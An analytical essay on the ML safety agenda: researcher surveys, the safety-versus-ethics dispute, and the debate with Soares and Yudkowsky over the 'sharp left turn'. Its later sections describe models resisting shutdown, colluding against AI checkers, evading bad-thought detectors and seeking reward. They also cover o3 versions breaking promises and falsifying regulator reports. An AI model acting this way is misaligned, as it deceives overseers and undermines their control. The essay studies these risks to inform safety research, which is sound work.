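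The omission looks more like selective emphasis than concealment, but it continued into 2023. In May of that year, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Hendrycks's summary of the roadmap he had written with colleagues. The summary opens with the 737 MAX crashes and lists power-seeking among the things to detect, but does not mention extinction. Two days later, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety released a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

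### Important, but not urgent

Whether the caution was necessary depends on what academics believed at the time. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a 17% response rate.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said society should prioritize AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it currently did, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks, beyond what more capable systems would achieve anyway, which is close to the rule that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. But its examples ranged from interpretability to policy research on the public benefits of AI, so a respondent could want more safety research without worrying about extinction.

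The roadmap probably did not cause this support. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 68% wanted AI safety, "broadly defined", to have higher priority.

A second question presented an argument by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. A capable system with an imperfect objective may push whatever the objective leaves out to extremes, and it will try to preserve itself and acquire resources in order to finish its task. Respondents then judged the problem in three ways:

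- 82% thought it at least moderately important, including 21% who placed it among the most important problems in the field.
- 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI.
- 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, while 40% thought it less valuable.

Most of these researchers therefore accepted that the problem was real but saw no special reason to work on it yet. They were a more promising audience than the eye-rolling suggests, and the roadmap's strategy of offering work that people could start immediately suited them.

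The survey's best-known figures are less reliable. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A different random group considered the same outcome arising from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that the discrepancy came from either chance differences between the groups or the tendency to find a more specific story more believable.

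The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The median answers to its extinction questions were again 5% or 10%. Critics objected that an organisation focused on existential risk had run the survey, and that the survey treated researchers' expertise as qualifying them to forecast AI's effects on society.

Katja Grace, who led the surveys, answered such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This last result is the strongest evidence that the headline figure was not produced by AI safety enthusiasts. It does not show that the forecasts are accurate, and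 Grace recommends treating them as rough estimates, but judging how academics received the agenda only requires knowing what they believed.

Newer surveys have had low response rates. AI Impacts puts the response rate of a larger 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at 4%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, of whom about 10% responded. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the conceptual alignment community's term for the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

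### What researchers thought their peers believed

People may avoid a subject because they think their colleagues look down on it, even if most of those colleagues privately take it seriously. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, misjudged their peers' views in this way. In May and June 2022, they asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what share of their peers would agree. The analysis covers 327 people who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible.

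According to one statement in the survey, AI decisions could plausibly lead, before the century ends, to a disaster no less severe than a full-scale nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), along with its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers". Respondents decided for themselves what AGI meant.

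Respondents were right that their peers were divided over AGI. They were badly wrong about several other subjects.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Existing techniques, scaled up, will be enough for any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
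| A model trained only on text could, in some sense, understand language | 51% | 49% |

Hendrycks and colleagues were right to expect resistance from much of their audience. No silent majority was waiting to discuss AGI, although 36% is too many people to call a fringe. The survey also gives some support to their choice of words, because 23% of respondents thought AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did but denied that AGI should be a priority. A paper about rare and severe hazards could reach these people more easily than one about superintelligence.

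The result on benchmarks is more awkward for ML safety, which relied on them to attract academics. The 88% were complaining about chasing scores, and a researcher can dislike that and still want a good test of whether a model is safe. But such broad agreement suggests that academics would not automatically respect a new benchmark.

The sample leaned towards people in the United States, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and towards Twitter users, since 37% of respondents had heard about the survey there. Michael and colleagues also suspect that respondents gave some answers to show which camp they belonged to as much as to say what they believed.

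Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's authors, had already argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that language researchers who wanted to counter hype often exaggerated the failures of language models. For example, they would cite an old system's failure in an experiment as if it applied to the best current systems. Bowman thought this damaged the field's credibility when it warned of present harms, such as biased screening of job applicants, and left it unprepared for the effects of much stronger systems. Because he was asking only for accurate reporting, readers could accept his argument without holding any view on existential risk.

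### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were experts who had been recommended informally. Of the 97, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates asked the researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous. Opinion was fairly evenly split. Some who rejected the argument expected developers to solve the problem as part of their normal work, or to catch faults in testing before release. Others replied that alignment need not be perfect, or that people have alignment problems too. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI.

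Only 55 of the interviewed researchers said whether they would work on alignment, and 13 of them were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific question or an incentive. Those who declined often had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. The roadmap and its benchmarks offered both specific questions and examples. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports, based on the interviews, that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their own field to philosophical writing.

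Even so, the interviews suggest that discussing the danger directly did less harm than Hendrycks and Woodside feared. Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work as a result. However, there was no comparison group, and it is much easier to discuss the danger in a patient private conversation than in a conference paper. Gates also tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments about doing alignment research, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates interest among researchers in general.

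Hendrycks and Woodside had written that most top AI researchers were unsympathetic to safety. Among Gates's interviewees, those at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments. The correlation was moderate, and the analysis tested many others, so it may be partly due to chance.

### The dispute with AI ethics

The roadmap's authors had worried about researchers who found existential risk too speculative. Some AI ethics researchers objected instead that safety research did harm by drawing attention away from biased and unfair systems already in use and from the inequalities of power behind them. They connected safety research to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and to the billionaires who funded effective altruism. Kroll and colleagues have since made a similar complaint about attention, and Talat and colleagues' critique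 of Delphi shows that ethics researchers could object to the technical work as well.

The point about funders had a factual basis, since philanthropies concerned with existential risk had paid for part of the research and many of the prizes. AI Impacts says of its own surveys that such money is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that to reduce bias it spends much of the money on paying respondents. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that funders buy particular answers, but it does not address the broader concern that they influence which questions researchers ask.

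The claim about attention is harder to test, because a person can worry about both distant and present harms even when a newspaper or a grantmaker has room for only one. Among the NLP researchers, the two concerns did not compete in any simple way. In one of the main patterns in their answers, the belief that AGI is important went together with concern about the carbon footprint of large models and about releasing systems that are easy to misuse. Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were also more likely than respondents overall to find a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that this pessimism may come from the harm that technology already does to these groups.

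Hendrycks and Woodside treated the criticism mainly as a threat to safety culture, and thought the field needed to offer a different perspective without provoking a backlash. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) object both to critics who attribute bad motives to the founders of AI safety and to people in AI safety who dismiss ethics as non-technical or irrelevant to humanity's future. They recommend that the two fields work on shared problems, but admit that some disagreements may be impossible to resolve.

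To look for shared problems, researchers compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, using software to analyse the wording of titles and abstracts. One of the researchers also labelled the risks and remedies in each paper by hand. Both fields studied unexplained decisions, poor benchmarks, distribution shift, misuse and weak governance, but often for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure. Ethics papers often involved the people a system affects, but safety papers almost never did.

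Safety and ethics papers grew more similar in wording over the years, mostly because safety papers moved towards ethics. AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change by making all papers sound alike. The overlap is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's finding that most co-authors came from the same side, since people can study the same problem without working together.

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued against tying AI safety closely to existential risk. They thought this could exclude researchers who came to safety by other routes, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubted forecasts of existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues had also left existential risk out of the roadmap's framing, but they did so because of their audience, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that much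 of the field is about problems other than existential risk.

### Did academics take up the problems?

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map that groups scientific papers by how they cite one another. They searched it for keywords such as "adversarial example" and "reward learning", read samples from the groups most likely to be relevant, and kept eight groups with 15,197 papers. This puts safety at about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in groups made up mostly of AI research.

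| Area | Papers | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Mostly adversarial examples |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | Explaining neural networks and extracting rules from them |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | Robots that learn from people |

Research on robustness grew from almost nothing before 2014, and the growth sped up sharply around 2017. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had led researchers to neglect related problems, and the submissions to the 2019 Safe ML workshop suggest that it had. Much of the work on reward learning aimed to make robots respond better to individual users and had little to do with worries about misspecified goals. Many academics were therefore working on safety topics for reasons other than those behind the agenda.

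Many of these counts depend on judgement. The study's main text estimates that 81% of one group of reward-learning papers were relevant, but its appendix gives 56%. The search also covered only three areas, which leaves out most of monitoring and systemic safety. ETO, a project that tracks research trends, had to write its own definition of AI safety because no authoritative one existed. This helps explain why Roytburg and Miller's share, about 6% for safety and ethics together, was so much higher.

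The map that Toner and Acharya used dates from before August 2021, and the roadmap appeared that September, so the roadmap cannot have caused the growth they found. Research on robustness and interpretability was already growing. Citations are a poor measure of what the roadmap added, because a researcher who already studied adversarial examples might cite it only to show that the subject matters. Clearer evidence would be growth in research on problems that few people had studied in 2021, such as limiting a model's power or using AI to improve institutional decisions.

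Some of the roadmap's subjects have lasted. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety papers, which run to July 2025, robustness was still the most common kind of remedy, and trojans and unfamiliar inputs were among the topics that most distinguished the safety papers from the ethics papers. But the ethics papers all came from two established conferences, while they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. They collected most of the safety papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, university groups, and the NeurIPS workshops on ML safety from 2022 to 2024.

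## Did this work address the hardest part of alignment?

In mid-2022, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that almost nobody in AI safety was working on the problem most likely to kill everyone. Neither named the 2021 roadmap, but if they were right, a safety method could pass every test researchers can run and still fail on the first system powerful enough to make the failure permanent.

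### The sharp left turn

Soares expected some developer's AI to become good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it could threaten the world more or less by itself. Its abilities would carry over to these subjects, but the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not. Soares called this change the "sharp left turn". The argument has four steps:

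1. Abilities generalise further than good aims.
2. The difference becomes dangerous when a system becomes broadly capable.
3. Safety methods that worked before that point may fail after it.
4. People may not get a second try.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong aims. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training can use to correct it, but a system with the wrong aim may behave perfectly on every training example, leaving nothing to correct. He also argued that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason, whereas a system can reason well in pursuit of almost any aim.

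Both writers relied on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes. Hunger and sexual desire did this well enough, and our ancestors could not have reasoned about genes. When humans became able to reason about them, they did not adopt reproduction as their overriding goal, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky considered human evolution the only known case of an optimising process producing a general intelligence.

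Soares illustrated the next two steps with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals stated in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and avoid stripping the landscape of resources. They also learn to answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn. It still judges situations accurately, as it was trained to, but it no longer accepts being shut down, because a shutdown would interfere with almost any aim it might have.

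Tests on weaker systems might not show how an AI would act once it could overthrow its developers. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI can seriously consider doing so only once it could succeed, so before then researchers would have to study toy versions of that choice. If their methods then failed on a system able to kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. He called the first attempt on such a system the "first critical try", and thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

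Both writers would have accepted a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and Soares thought it silly to look for provable guarantees. Soares also considered the problem about as hard as other problems science has solved, and was pessimistic mainly because so few people were trying to solve it.

### What could a benchmark show?

The argument affects the roadmap's tools differently. A robustness benchmark such as ImageNet-R tests whether an ability survives a change in the data, and Soares expects abilities to survive. An image classifier also has no aims of the relevant kind, so its score is no evidence about whether an agent's aims would survive. Robustness research is more directly relevant when it protects a learned objective, one of the uses Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

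Soares did comment on a benchmark of roughly this kind, from Stuart Armstrong's group. A classifier learns from labelled pictures of faces in which the expression always matches a word written on the picture, so the labels could refer to either. Unlabelled pictures break the match, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The classifier should detect that two rules fit its labels and prompt a person to choose the right one.

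Soares thought this was worth building but did not see how it would help anyone give a broadly capable AI a chosen aim in the first place. Armstrong answered that philosophy and mathematics had reached their limits, perhaps temporarily, and that experiments were now producing new theoretical ideas.

Soares said that if a model answers questions from moral datasets as well as it answers other questions, that is little evidence either way about how hard alignment is. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this does not make a more intelligent chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. Soares expected models to improve on such measures and create a false sense of security. In AISI's later tests, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it could say that attacking was harmful. This supports the narrower point that a model's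 moral knowledge does not necessarily control its behavior.

Anomaly detectors have a different weakness. After a sharp left turn, nearly everything the system did might look unlike what it did in training. The detector would then either flag behavior constantly or need a threshold so high that it missed dangerous behavior.

Yudkowsky added that when developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they train it partly to have better thoughts and partly to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. This is a reason not to train against the detector. Developers can still use it as an alarm, though a system that understood the alarm might avoid setting it off.

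### The plans Soares reviewed

In a second post, Soares considered whether each of about a dozen plans for dealing with advanced AI addressed the sharp left turn. Hendrycks's work was not among them, so Soares gave no verdict on ML safety as a programme. But two of the plans overlapped with ML safety: Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on truthful AI and the interpretability research Neel Nanda had written about.

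Soares thought most of the plans assumed the hard part was already solved. To keep an AI truthful after its abilities grow rapidly, for instance, developers would first need a way to keep it pursuing any chosen aim, even one as simple as making diamonds. Eric Drexler had suggested using many narrow AI services instead of one general agent, but Soares expected someone else to build the general agent before the services could prevent it. Soares supported attempts at agreements between developers or governments, which the post associates with Critch, but expected them to fail. Soares thought good enough global coordination would count as a win, but that the world was nowhere near it and would still need technical solutions.

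Soares was more positive about theoretical work by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, both of whom MIRI supported. He was also more positive about John Wentworth's search for concepts that any intelligent system would use, since such concepts might let people understand what an advanced AI was thinking about. Soares strongly supported interpretability research too, but he had little hope that it would advance far enough for people to understand and redirect the first general AI.

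Most of the post was invented dialogue, and Soares warned that it might misrepresent the people in it. Some of them objected. A co-author of the work on truthful AI replied that the group had never presented truthfulness as a plan for solving alignment's central problems. A researcher working on eliciting latent knowledge said that the method was meant for a different part of alignment and would be one ingredient of a solution.

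### Safetywashing

Soares also suspected that some newcomers were doing capabilities research "with a thin veneer of alignment research". Yudkowsky accused almost everyone in the field of picking problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish. In 2022, forum users began to use the word "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for relabelling ordinary research as safety research. The 2024 study *Safetywashing* applied the word to benchmark scores that mostly reflect general capability.

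Christiano (2022) accepted part of the charge in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he thought many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drifted towards the most tractable problems. ML safety was especially open to this criticism because it deliberately included topics, such as adversarial examples, that academics were already studying for other reasons.

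Research can be useful whatever its label or motive. The charge is more serious as a complaint about how the field divides its effort. If any project with a safety label can attract money and prestige, researchers have less reason to attempt the hardest problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule about general capability only partly protects against this. Researchers can use it to identify a project that merely makes models more capable, but not to determine whether a real improvement in a safety metric has anything to do with the main danger.

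### Arguing from the limit

Hendrycks and Woodside had criticised this style of argument in 2022, shortly before Soares's posts appeared. They called it asymptotic reasoning, meaning reasoning about what happens as an AI's abilities grow without limit. They objected that every safety measure and every possible way of directing an AI would fail against an unlimited opponent, so the argument would leave researchers with nothing to do. Defenders can use better AI too, so Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to compare how fast the attacking and defending systems were improving.

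This is a good reply to anyone who assumes an all-powerful opponent or insists on a proof of safety. It is weaker against Soares and Yudkowsky, whose standard was a better than even chance of avoiding mass death. Their argument requires an AI well ahead of people and of any other AI that might stop it, but not one with unlimited abilities.

Hendrycks and Woodside also thought people applied Goodhart's law too broadly. In their view, it applies to stand-ins for what people want, such as the number of people smiling, and does not show that every objective leads to disaster. They accepted that any objective developers give an AI will contain errors, and that optimisation can magnify them. They wanted developers to keep refining the objective, include several kinds of good in it, and use detectors to make its errors harder to exploit.

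A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent chooses the plan with the highest score, and a share q of all plans contain a loophole that guarantees the top score. If the agent considers n plans at random, the chance that it chooses a loophole is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one plan in 1,000 exploits a loophole in the objective, and an agent chooses such a plan whenever it finds one, then an agent that considers ten plans will exploit a loophole about 1% of the time, while an agent that considers 10,000 almost always will. Removing 99% of the loopholes cuts the second agent's rate to about 10%, but an agent that considers a million plans will still almost certainly find one. Refining the objective therefore helps a lot at any given level of ability, as Hendrycks and Woodside argued, but more capable agents require further refinement.

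People also find it hard to state what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often mix things people want for their own sake with things they want only as a means. Modelling basic goods such as wellbeing and friendship, as Hendrycks and Woodside prefer, might reduce this error.

However, Soares's argument would apply even if developers had a perfect objective to train on, as he assumed for the sake of argument in the dialogue with the researcher Vivek Hebbar. Much of what humans can do comes from culture and textbooks, which developed far faster than genes. An AI might likewise gain abilities from sources other than the training that shaped its aims, and a better objective would not solve that problem.

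### Setting AI against AI

Hendrycks and Woodside hoped that other systems could restrain an AI with a flawed objective. Large companies pursue profit, but they do not generally have rival executives killed, because governments punish murder. The United States constitution similarly relies on ambitious officials to check one another. Hendrycks and Woodside suggested AI equivalents, including artificial consciences, watchdogs and lie detectors.

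Hendrycks and Woodside thought neural networks could learn to judge by standards as well as rules. Tax law consists mainly of precise rules, and multinational companies find ways round them. A judge in a criminal trial can also apply standards, by considering intent or asking whether someone acted reasonably.

The agenda's proponents acknowledged that collusion between AI systems was a serious concern, and they did not expect people to be able to restrain a system far more intelligent than all others. A standard also works only if the system being judged is not too much more intelligent than the judge. They therefore considered it extremely important never to let one AI get that far ahead.

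Yudkowsky expected very advanced AIs to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. In one example, an AI that wants staples designs a tiny machine, and another AI that wants paperclips checks the design for danger. The designer could promise the checker half the universe in return for approval. If each could verify the other's commitments by examining its code, humans could not rely on the check.

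Christiano thought early systems would be too messy for this kind of reasoning. Developers would also not need to rely on the checker's incentives, because they could use training to select systems that raise convincing objections to other systems' plans. Both replies are more persuasive for AIs near human ability than for AIs far beyond it. Much of the disagreement about checks and balances therefore depends on how suddenly abilities increase and how evenly they spread.

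### Partial safeguards and slow feedback

Hendrycks and Woodside also objected to treating safety as all or nothing. Humanity either survives or does not, but its probability of survival can take any value between zero and one. Security specialists who face intelligent enemies usually try to make attacks harder rather than impossible. Yudkowsky's own standard was also a probability, so the disagreement is about whether partial safeguards would fail separately, as the Swiss cheese model assumes. Yudkowsky expected that a rapid gain in AI capability would break many of them at about the same time.

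The last objection was about the pace of research. Nobody knows which kind of system will first surpass people, so theorists who start by imagining a superintelligence get little feedback on whether they are making progress. They may also have no tested methods ready if a crisis suddenly makes governments pay attention.

Soares's own estimate supports part of this criticism. Soares thought that, at the previous decade's rate of progress, theorists such as Kosoy and Garrabrant would need about a century to explain minds well enough to align them. But quick feedback helps only when it concerns the right problem. Researchers can raise a detector's AUROC every month and still not know whether it would detect a system that was trying to evade it.

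### Positions in between

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. He also agreed that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures might not force them to solve it in time. Christiano accepted that people had to succeed on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky often treated this as if it meant that nothing learned beforehand would help.

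Deception was one of Christiano's examples. Yudkowsky had argued that once an AI starts to deceive its developers, it may hide all the problems that appear later. Christiano replied that researchers could study deception in advance and, if they solved it, move on to the later problems. He also expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it.

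Christiano did not expect a sudden jump from safe training to dangerous use either, since developers could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased. He thought animal breeding was a better analogy than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought that if people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, humans would quite likely have both traits at today's levels of intelligence, though the process might still break down at much higher levels.

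In comments under Soares's second post, Christiano asked for a concrete account of what an AI would be doing when its alignment failed, such as reasoning in longer chains or continuing to learn by trial and error after release. He had looked at possibilities like these and found real problems, but none that seemed fatal to ARC's approach. He thought Soares's objection was like telling a cryptographer who is defending against one known kind of attack that the real difficulty is security in general.

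A commenter answered that finding a concrete statement of the problem might be the hard part. If so, researchers who work only on problems they can already describe would miss it. That is possible, but another reader noted the opposite risk, that someone could spend any amount of time trying to describe a problem that does not exist.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, also took part in Soares's dialogues and replied that Soares's view had perhaps a 20% chance of being right. In 2022, Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann restated the alignment problem in terms of deep learning. They argued that a model trained on human feedback might learn how people judge it and behave well to earn reward. They also argued that it might form goals that extend beyond its training tasks and seek power to achieve them. Researchers can look for each of these developments in existing models, and none requires a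 sudden leap in ability.

Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* took its title from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large systems behave in ways that their parts do not. That argument allows for surprises like the one Soares feared, though Steinhardt also thought the Philosophy camp underrated experiments.

### Do models learn to please their graders?

Experiments can investigate some of these disagreements, including whether training for ability changes a model's aims, whether such changes appear early enough to study, and whether more varied training prevents them. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, investigated the first two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

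The researchers looked for reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its prediction of what its grader will reward. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs, for example during reinforcement learning. A reward-seeking model is hard to tell apart from one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, because both behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend.

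They took a model and trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a behaviour f and another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies do f:

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

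At first the behaviours were harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew as training continued. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

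They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents also state that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The odds that the early version broke its promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing the task. For the late version, they were about 68 times as high. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

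These results support Soares and Yudkowsky's concern that good behaviour can depend on something other than a good aim. The late version broke its promise least often when its documents described a grader that favoured honesty, so a developer who saw only that condition might have thought it the more honest of the two versions. Højmark and colleagues also warn that the usual remedy, training on a wider range of tasks, may not help, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well on those tasks too.

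But the experiment does not show alignment breaking down as abilities grow, because these versions had not yet had safety training. The change was also visible in a model that could not take over the world, and it appeared gradually during training. Both facts favour Christiano's view that researchers can study such problems in advance.

The measurement has weaknesses. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The researchers had checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

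### Does it always happen?

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after similar reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project for a course, and it concerned a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result. It does count against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

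The nonprofit Redwood Research also considers the outcome far from certain. Its *Fitness-Seekers* cites inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable there. An aligned model can then score nearly as well as one that only seeks reward, so training is less likely to favour the reward-seeking model. This supports Hendrycks and Woodside's hope that particular interventions can reduce the risk, though Højmark and colleagues call the technique only a partial remedy.

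Other findings support the pessimists' view. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, from ICML 2026, describes four kinds of game with hidden loopholes, including one that lets a model tamper with its reward and one in which it evaluates itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to.

Training a model to exploit flaws also seems to have wider effects. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one question of programming style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The weaker result for Kimi K2.5 matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat, according to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Aims can therefore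 generalise beyond the tasks on which they were learned, though in these cases the aims were bad.

More varied training might even make the problem worse. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes dominant more easily when the training tasks are more varied, even if it is rare at first. This is because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, unlike a habit suited to only one. A toy model cannot establish that real models behave this way, but if they do, the varied data that helped classifiers cope with distribution shift could make agents more likely to seek reward.

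### Evolution or breeding?

Recent research also bears on the dispute about evolution. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how traits spread during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Cov, the covariance, is positive when w is higher on average for answers with the trait than for those without it.

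Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. If training multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%. Flattery can spread even if developers don't reward it, as long as it happens to accompany something they do reward, which is why Soubki and colleagues call the process hitchhiking. Their estimates closely matched the results when they trained language models.

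This makes the comparison with evolution more than a loose metaphor, which strengthens Soares and Yudkowsky's argument. But a breeder can also use such equations to predict which unwanted traits will come along with a wanted one, and then change what to select for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, similarly introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can deal with the causes of misaligned traits. If that succeeds, Christiano's comparison with breeding will fit better.

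Soares was asked in effect whether any evidence could count against the sharp left turn, and named two kinds that might. One was a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined the theory. The other was AI passing certain thresholds of ability without the predicted break. Soares did not specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognise them when AI reached them, so nobody else can check whether the models of 2026 have already passed them.
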